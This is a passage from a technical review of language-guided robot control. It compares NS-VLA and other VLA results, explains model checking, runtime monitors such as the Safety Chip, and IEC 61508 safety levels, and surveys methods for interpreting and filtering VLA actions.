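Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, test the combination the survey recommends. Their system adds a plan to VLA-Adapter, a small VLA. The plan is built from a set of seven symbols: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. A hand-written grammar turns "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, close the drawer. The VLA receives the original instruction and the current step.

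NS-VLA moves on to the next step only when a small network classifies the current one as finished. For picking and placing, the gripper must also pass a fixed check. "Pick" counts as done only if the gripper has received a command to close and its fingers are still some distance apart, which means there is probably something between them.

The researchers gave each model only five demonstrations per task. NS-VLA then practiced in simulation and learned from its successful attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

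| Test | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial relations | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| LIBERO, objects | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| LIBERO, goals | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 29.3 | 42.0 |
| LIBERO, average | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 45.4 | 51.8 |
| Real robot, 100 trials each | 40.0 | 60.0 |

The largest gain on LIBERO is on long tasks, where a plan ought to help most. It is also the least certain, because VLA-Adapter's results on these tasks varied widely between training runs, giving its 29.3% a standard error of 14.7 points. The difference on LIBERO-Plus is more statistically certain, with NS-VLA succeeding on 77 more of the 1,200 variants tested, although this statistical comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs.

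It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from following the plan. When Zhu and colleagues removed the part of the system that tracks the plan, success on long tasks fell by only 2.6 points, from 40.6% to 38.0%. Removing the practice stage lowered success by 12.4 points. On the real robot, NS-VLA led by 20 points even on tasks that only required picking something up. A one-step plan gives the VLA no extra information, so that gain must come from differences in training or from chance. The symbols seem to have helped mainly by dividing the demonstrations into reusable pieces, so that every example of "pick" could improve picking in all the other tasks.

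In one test run, the VLA appeared to compensate for a step the grammar missed. The reworded instruction ended with a request to make sure the drawer was closed, but the grammar produced only two steps, pick and place. The robot closed the drawer anyway, presumably because the VLA still had the full sentence.

NS-VLA's 76.5% is far from the best score on LIBERO. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise another VLA from 48.9% to 99.0%, and from 17.3% to 97.6% on long tasks, with no symbolic plan. This fits the analogy with Ng and Jordan, in which structure matters most when data are scarce. But the VLA trained on the same kinds of task that the benchmark tests, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

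Symbols have a clearer advantage when the hard part is deciding what to do. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the facts that matter to a household task and writes them into a PDDL problem file, which a planner solves. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated home environment and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, well ahead of models that chose each action directly from images. These simulators accept commands such as opening a cabinet, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could physically open one.

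A small experiment on a real two-armed robot points the other way. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. When Astra controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional robotics software. When it had to choose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on an easier test. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells AI training data, and the study covers a few fixed setups. Direct control also cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments for the model's slow responses. If the result holds more widely, a robot may not need a specialized VLA. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team as its general models began to run robots.

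### Tellex and Watkins on the field's main bet

Tellex and Watkins, who also co-wrote the survey, argue in *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field* (June 2026) that robotics has pieces of theories but still lacks one organizing principle like chemistry's periodic table. The closest that Tellex has found is the POMDP, the model of action under uncertainty that her group used to search for objects. It covers everything a robot can do, with a hidden state of the world, noisy observations of it, actions that change it, and a reward that defines the goal.

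The drawback of POMDPs is that they are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve all of them. Tellex compares them to Python, since no algorithm can predict what every Python program will do, but people write useful ones all the time. Much of her group's work has therefore added structure to POMDPs so that a robot can solve the ones it needs.

Tellex and Watkins say most of the money and effort is now going into a different approach. Companies including Physical Intelligence, Figure, Google DeepMind and Tesla are betting that combining data, VLAs and reinforcement learning will produce a generalist robot. They pretrain a VLA on text and images from the internet, finetune it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, and let the robot improve through practice. A second bet is that practice will eventually matter more than the other two, once a robot is good enough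 to gather its own experience.

The LIBERO results show how much learning from practice depends on starting with a model "good enough" to succeed sometimes. The VLA in *PRICE the Action Chunks* could already complete some of the long tasks before it began to practice. When Zhu and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning on VLA-Adapter, the model failed all 640 practice attempts on long tasks, so it had no successes to learn from. NS-VLA, which uses a symbolic plan, succeeded 195 times.

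Tellex and Watkins write that the bet on data, vision-language-action models and reinforcement learning "might be the paradigm" but "might also be dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen. Priestley isolated the gas in 1774 and saw that candles burned brighter in it. He explained this with the prevailing theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and he defended that theory until he died.

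## Can the robot's behavior be explained or proved safe?

A success rate counts putting a bowl on the wrong shelf and hitting someone with the bowl as one failure each, so anyone who has to work next to the robot needs to know more than its success rate. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* argues that formal representations help because people can interpret them and prove things about them.

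A person can read a formula to see what goal the robot is pursuing, but may also want to know why it took a particular action, or want proof that it will meet its specification. A system can provide one of these without the others. For example, Lang2LTL's formula shows that the robot must visit the bank first, but not why the software matched "the bank" to a particular branch. A proof that the robot will never enter a room doesn't explain why it just turned left.

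Cohen and colleagues use "safety" to mean the safe operation of a robot around people and property. They distinguish semantic safety from physical safety. Semantic safety depends on what places and objects are, as in the rules "never enter the nursery" and "keep a full cup of coffee upright." Physical safety means avoiding collisions and staying within the limits of the robot's joints, speeds and torques. Formal methods that use language models mostly deal with semantic safety. Many methods for physical safety don't involve language and build the limits into the calculation of the robot's path.

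### How software proves that a robot will obey a formula

Suppose a hall connects a kitchen, a study and a nursery, and the robot must obey G ¬nursery ("never be in the nursery"). Model checking tests a controller that already exists. The software turns the formula's negation into an automaton, then searches every combination of the model's states and the automaton's states for a route that violates the formula. If there is none, the controller obeys the formula in every situation the model covers. A route that violates it is called a counterexample, which might be hall, kitchen, hall, study, hall, nursery for a controller that always cleans the room it has visited least recently.

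Synthesis builds a controller that is correct by construction. For G ¬nursery, the software starts with W₀, the set of all states outside the nursery, and repeatedly removes the states that the robot can't safely stay in or leave:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where some action has all its possible results in Wₖ

When the set stops shrinking, the software allows only actions that are sure to keep the robot inside it. If the hall slopes and the robot's wheels may slip, the robot could slide from the hall into the nursery whatever it does, so the first round removes the hall. A robot in the kitchen then has to stay there and can't obey a command to fetch a mug from the study. The software can report that the task is impossible because the robot could slide into the nursery.

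Both methods need a model of everything that chooses or changes the robot's actions. Nobody has a usable model of this kind for a large language model. A runtime monitor avoids the problem by checking each action just before the robot carries it out. For G ¬nursery, it works like this:

1. The monitor's automaton has two states, "satisfied so far" and "violated". It moves to "violated" if `nursery` becomes true, and stays there.
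2. The language model proposes "walk to the nursery".
3. The monitor predicts that `nursery` would be true after this action.
4. That would move the automaton to "violated", so the monitor rejects the action and the robot doesn't move.
5. The language model proposes something else.

Checking one step ahead is enough if the robot can always stand still. A robot moving at speed can't stop immediately, so its monitor also has to reject actions that would make a violation unavoidable later.

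A monitor can't fully enforce some rules by rejecting actions. For example, no single action permanently violates "If you open the fridge, close it later", written G(open → F closed), because the robot could always close the fridge afterwards. The monitor can refuse to let the robot finish while the fridge is open, but it can't make the robot close it.

### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) added a monitor of this kind to an agent that uses GPT-4 to choose a robot's actions. Tellex is a co-author of the paper, and the survey presents the system as an example of combining the flexibility of language models with the guarantees of LTL.

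An expert writes the constraints in English, GPT-4 helps translate them into LTL, and the expert checks the result. The software joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into one automaton. When the monitor rejects an action, GPT-4 writes an explanation from the constraints and the change that would have broken them. The explanation goes into the prompt for the agent's next attempt. In one example, the agent tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf. The monitor rejected this because the constraints also required the agent to put the mail on a table and visit the television.

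A person can learn from these explanations why the monitor blocked an action, but not why GPT-4 proposed it. The explanations could also be wrong, since a language model writes them. A wrong explanation might lead to a worse plan, but it can't get a forbidden action past the monitor, because the automaton determines which actions are blocked.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, with one to five constraints per task. They compared it with the same agent without constraints, and with a version that had the constraints in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal and the percentage that broke no constraint. The first test had constraints only on the order of visiting rooms, and the second also had constraints on objects.

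| Agent | Rooms: reached goal | Rooms: safe | Objects: reached goal | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Constraints in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 | 54 | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

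The 100% scores mainly confirm that the software works as designed, because the automaton that blocks violations also defines what counts as one, and the simulator gives it the exact location of everything. The results with unchecked formulas are more informative. Mistranslations let some violations through and also blocked good plans, so the robot completed fewer tasks. More precise English made little difference to the agent with the constraints in its prompt, so ambiguous wording was probably not its main problem.

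The researchers also tried two tasks on a Spot robot, with up to ten constraints each. The Safety Chip agent was safe in 100% of runs and reached the goal in 98%. The agent with constraints in its prompt also reached the goal in 98% of runs but was safe in only 34%, and it was never safe with more than five constraints. Code as Policies reached the goal in 53% and was safe in 55%, although it lacked the feedback that let the other two revise their plans. In three further tests where the constraints contradicted the task, the Safety Chip agent stopped without breaking a constraint, while the others tried to finish the task and broke one. These experiments used GPT-4 from June 2023. A newer model might follow a list of constraints much better, but it would still offer no guarantee.

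### What the guarantee depends on

Yang and colleagues assume that the robot always knows which predicates are true and correctly predicts what its actions will do. For the tests on Spot, they also assume that the expert-checked formulas contain no mistranslations and that nothing breaks mechanically. Any of these assumptions can fail outside the laboratory.

The formula has to match what the person meant. One of the paper's illustrations translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with the operator U, which requires the fish to go into the fridge at some point. A robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish obeys the English sentence but violates the formula. The constraints in the appendix use "weak until" instead, which doesn't require this. An expert could easily miss the difference, and some formulas are much harder to read. The formula for "you can visit hallway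 at most three times" mentions the hallway 13 times. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. This somewhat supports the survey's claim about interpretability, but only for people who know LTL.

The robot must also detect the predicates correctly. The survey calls this a key challenge, because sensors are noisy and capture only part of the scene. If a camera system mistakes the nursery for the study, the monitor will let the robot in. Finally, the model of the world must be accurate. If a family moves the crib into the study and nobody updates the map, the robot can obey G ¬nursery and still drive near the sleeping baby.

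Suppose, using invented numbers, that the translation is right 95% of the time, detection is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then right about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.99). In the other 6% of cases, the proof is still valid, but it concerns the wrong rule or the wrong situation. The 94% figure is too high for a long task, in which the robot must detect the predicates repeatedly. If each of 100 detections had an independent 1% chance of error, all of them would be right only 37% of the time.

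### Do safety standards require a proof?

Cohen and colleagues write that "ISO 61508" requires a mathematical proof that a robotic system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it covers electronic safety systems in general, not just robots. Its first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers or industry-specific standards set the level according to the risk, so no single failure rate applies to every system.

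A SIL applies to a single safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens a gate, as Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains. The target depends on how often the function has to work:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
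| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The survey's figure is therefore the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. It amounts to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation.

IEC 61508 doesn't require a mathematical proof of the rate either. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random, but IEC accepts that they generally can't do the same for systematic failures, which include design mistakes and software bugs. Developers may claim to have met the target if they have followed all the standard's requirements. According to a later part of the series, which IEC published in 2024, the standard gives techniques such as formal methods different levels of recommendation. Escher Technologies, which sells verification software, says on its page *Embedded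 Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods* that the standard recommends formal methods for specifying software safety requirements at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the previous version required "performance level d" for safety-related control functions. That level allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is at least ten times stricter than the survey's figure. The 2025 version largely replaces this single requirement with a list of safety functions and a suggested level for each. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard about the robot itself, excludes service robots and consumer products, so it wouldn't apply to a household robot that has to stay out of a nursery.

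The survey is right that learned systems have trouble meeting these standards. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't permit artificial intelligence, partly because a neural network's specification is only implicit in its training data and partly because nobody can review the network as they would ordinary code. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC proposes ways to use AI in safety functions, and work is under way to turn it into a standard.

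A factory may still be able to use a VLA if conventional equipment keeps people safe whatever the network does. For example, a light barrier can stop the arm when someone walks in, without any information about the arm's task. But the barrier can't enforce a constraint such as "keep the coffee upright", so conventional equipment works much better for physical safety than for semantic safety.

### Is there a pathway for deep learning?

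Cohen and colleagues judged in 2024 that deep learning methods "do not have a clear pathway" to this level of interpretability and safety. At the time, researchers had done little to examine the inside of robot networks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the work on RT-1 included maps of the network's attention but no analysis of its internal representations. Since the survey, researchers have found ways to read and change some of those representations and to add external checks. None of this work proves that a VLA will do what someone asks.

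*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a way to change a VLA's behavior without retraining it, by adjusting its activations (the numbers the network computes at each layer). The researchers compared these activations with the network's embeddings for words and found directions that correspond to ideas such as speed. Changing the activations along these directions changed the robot's actions. The researchers concede that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of conventional robotics, where engineers have explicit equations for the robot's motion.

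Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, turned this idea into a controller. They trained "linear observers", which estimate a quantity from the activations h as w · h + b, where training sets w and b. If the estimate is outside its permitted range, the controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. For one observer, that change is

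new h = h + (target − estimate) × w / |w|²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer estimates the gripper will be 4 cm above the table, and the rule requires at least 10 cm. The controller shifts h until the estimate is 10 cm. In tests with π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot, the method improved compliance with constraints while the robot still did its tasks, and it added only about 1% to the computing time. However, the formula guarantees only the observer's estimate, not the gripper's actual height, because the rest of the network may not respond to the change as expected.

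Explaining why a VLA acted is harder than steering it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Researchers run a network on two inputs, such as "pick up the bowl" and "pick up the cup", and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the robot's action changes, those activations help connect the instruction to the action, so the method could help locate the fault when a VLA ignores its instruction. The study also cites work by Grant and colleagues on five VLAs, which found that averaging activations across tokens destroys information the robot needs to act, even when the activations can still be reconstructed well. This means that an explanation can closely fit a network's activations but omit information that controls the robot.

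Another option is to train the network to obey formulas. *Logic-VLA* (2026) gives a VLA a temporal-logic formula along with the instruction. The model learns first from demonstrations that satisfy the formula, then from matched pairs of attempts in which only one satisfies it. The robot can receive a different formula in each new setting. Training should make violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the formula is only one more input to a neural network.

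A safety filter can rule out some violations, because it changes the VLA's commands before they reach the motors. *Logic-VLA* lists several examples, including filters based on control barrier functions. In a simple version, with invented numbers, an arm must stay at least 0.2 m from a person who is d meters away. The filter limits its speed toward the person to

v ≤ k × (d − 0.2)

With k = 1 per second and d = 0.5 m, the limit is 0.3 m/s. If the VLA commands 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.3 m/s. The limit shrinks to zero as d approaches 0.2 m, so the arm never gets closer than that. This proof holds for any network, however badly trained. It assumes that the person stands still, that the robot measures d exactly and that the arm responds at once. More elaborate filters can relax these assumptions, but they still need a model of the robot and its surroundings.

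Filters work well for distances and speeds, but whether a robot is "in the nursery" is harder to measure. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predicates by comparing embeddings. A monitor could treat `nursery` as true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to those of reference photographs of the nursery. Temporal operators then combine such predicates as in LTL. This avoids building a separate nursery detector, but the monitor may mistake a similar-looking playroom for the nursery.

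Kapoor and colleagues calibrate their predicates with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding errors. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, use it to monitor temporal-logic formulas from camera images. Their monitor estimates a safety margin for each basic condition. If a car must stay 2 m from a pedestrian and is 2.6 m away, the margin is 0.6 m. To combine conditions, the monitor takes the smallest margin for "and" and the largest for "or". These operations can't increase the largest error, so engineers can change the rule without recalibrating as long as it uses the same basic conditions. On a simulated or recorded benchmark of this kind, the certified margins may still be too cautious to be useful, and which of the two monitors did better depended on how far back in time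 the rule looked.

To calibrate such a monitor, engineers compare its estimates with the true margins in n test runs and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate α, they take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and subtract it from every new estimate. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th error. If that error is 0.4 m, an estimated margin of 0.6 m becomes a certified margin of 0.2 m. The true margin will be at least as large as the certified one in 95% of new runs if they resemble the test runs. This guarantee does not extend to crossroads where the monitor was not calibrated.

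A 5% error rate is also far above the rates in IEC 61508. The two are not directly comparable, since the 5% is per run and the IEC 61508 rates are per hour, and a wrong margin doesn't always cause an accident. But certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per run in this way would take at least 99,999 test runs. Testing the whole robot takes a similar effort. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night could do this in about four months, but the result would apply only to that version of the network and the conditions the robots worked in.
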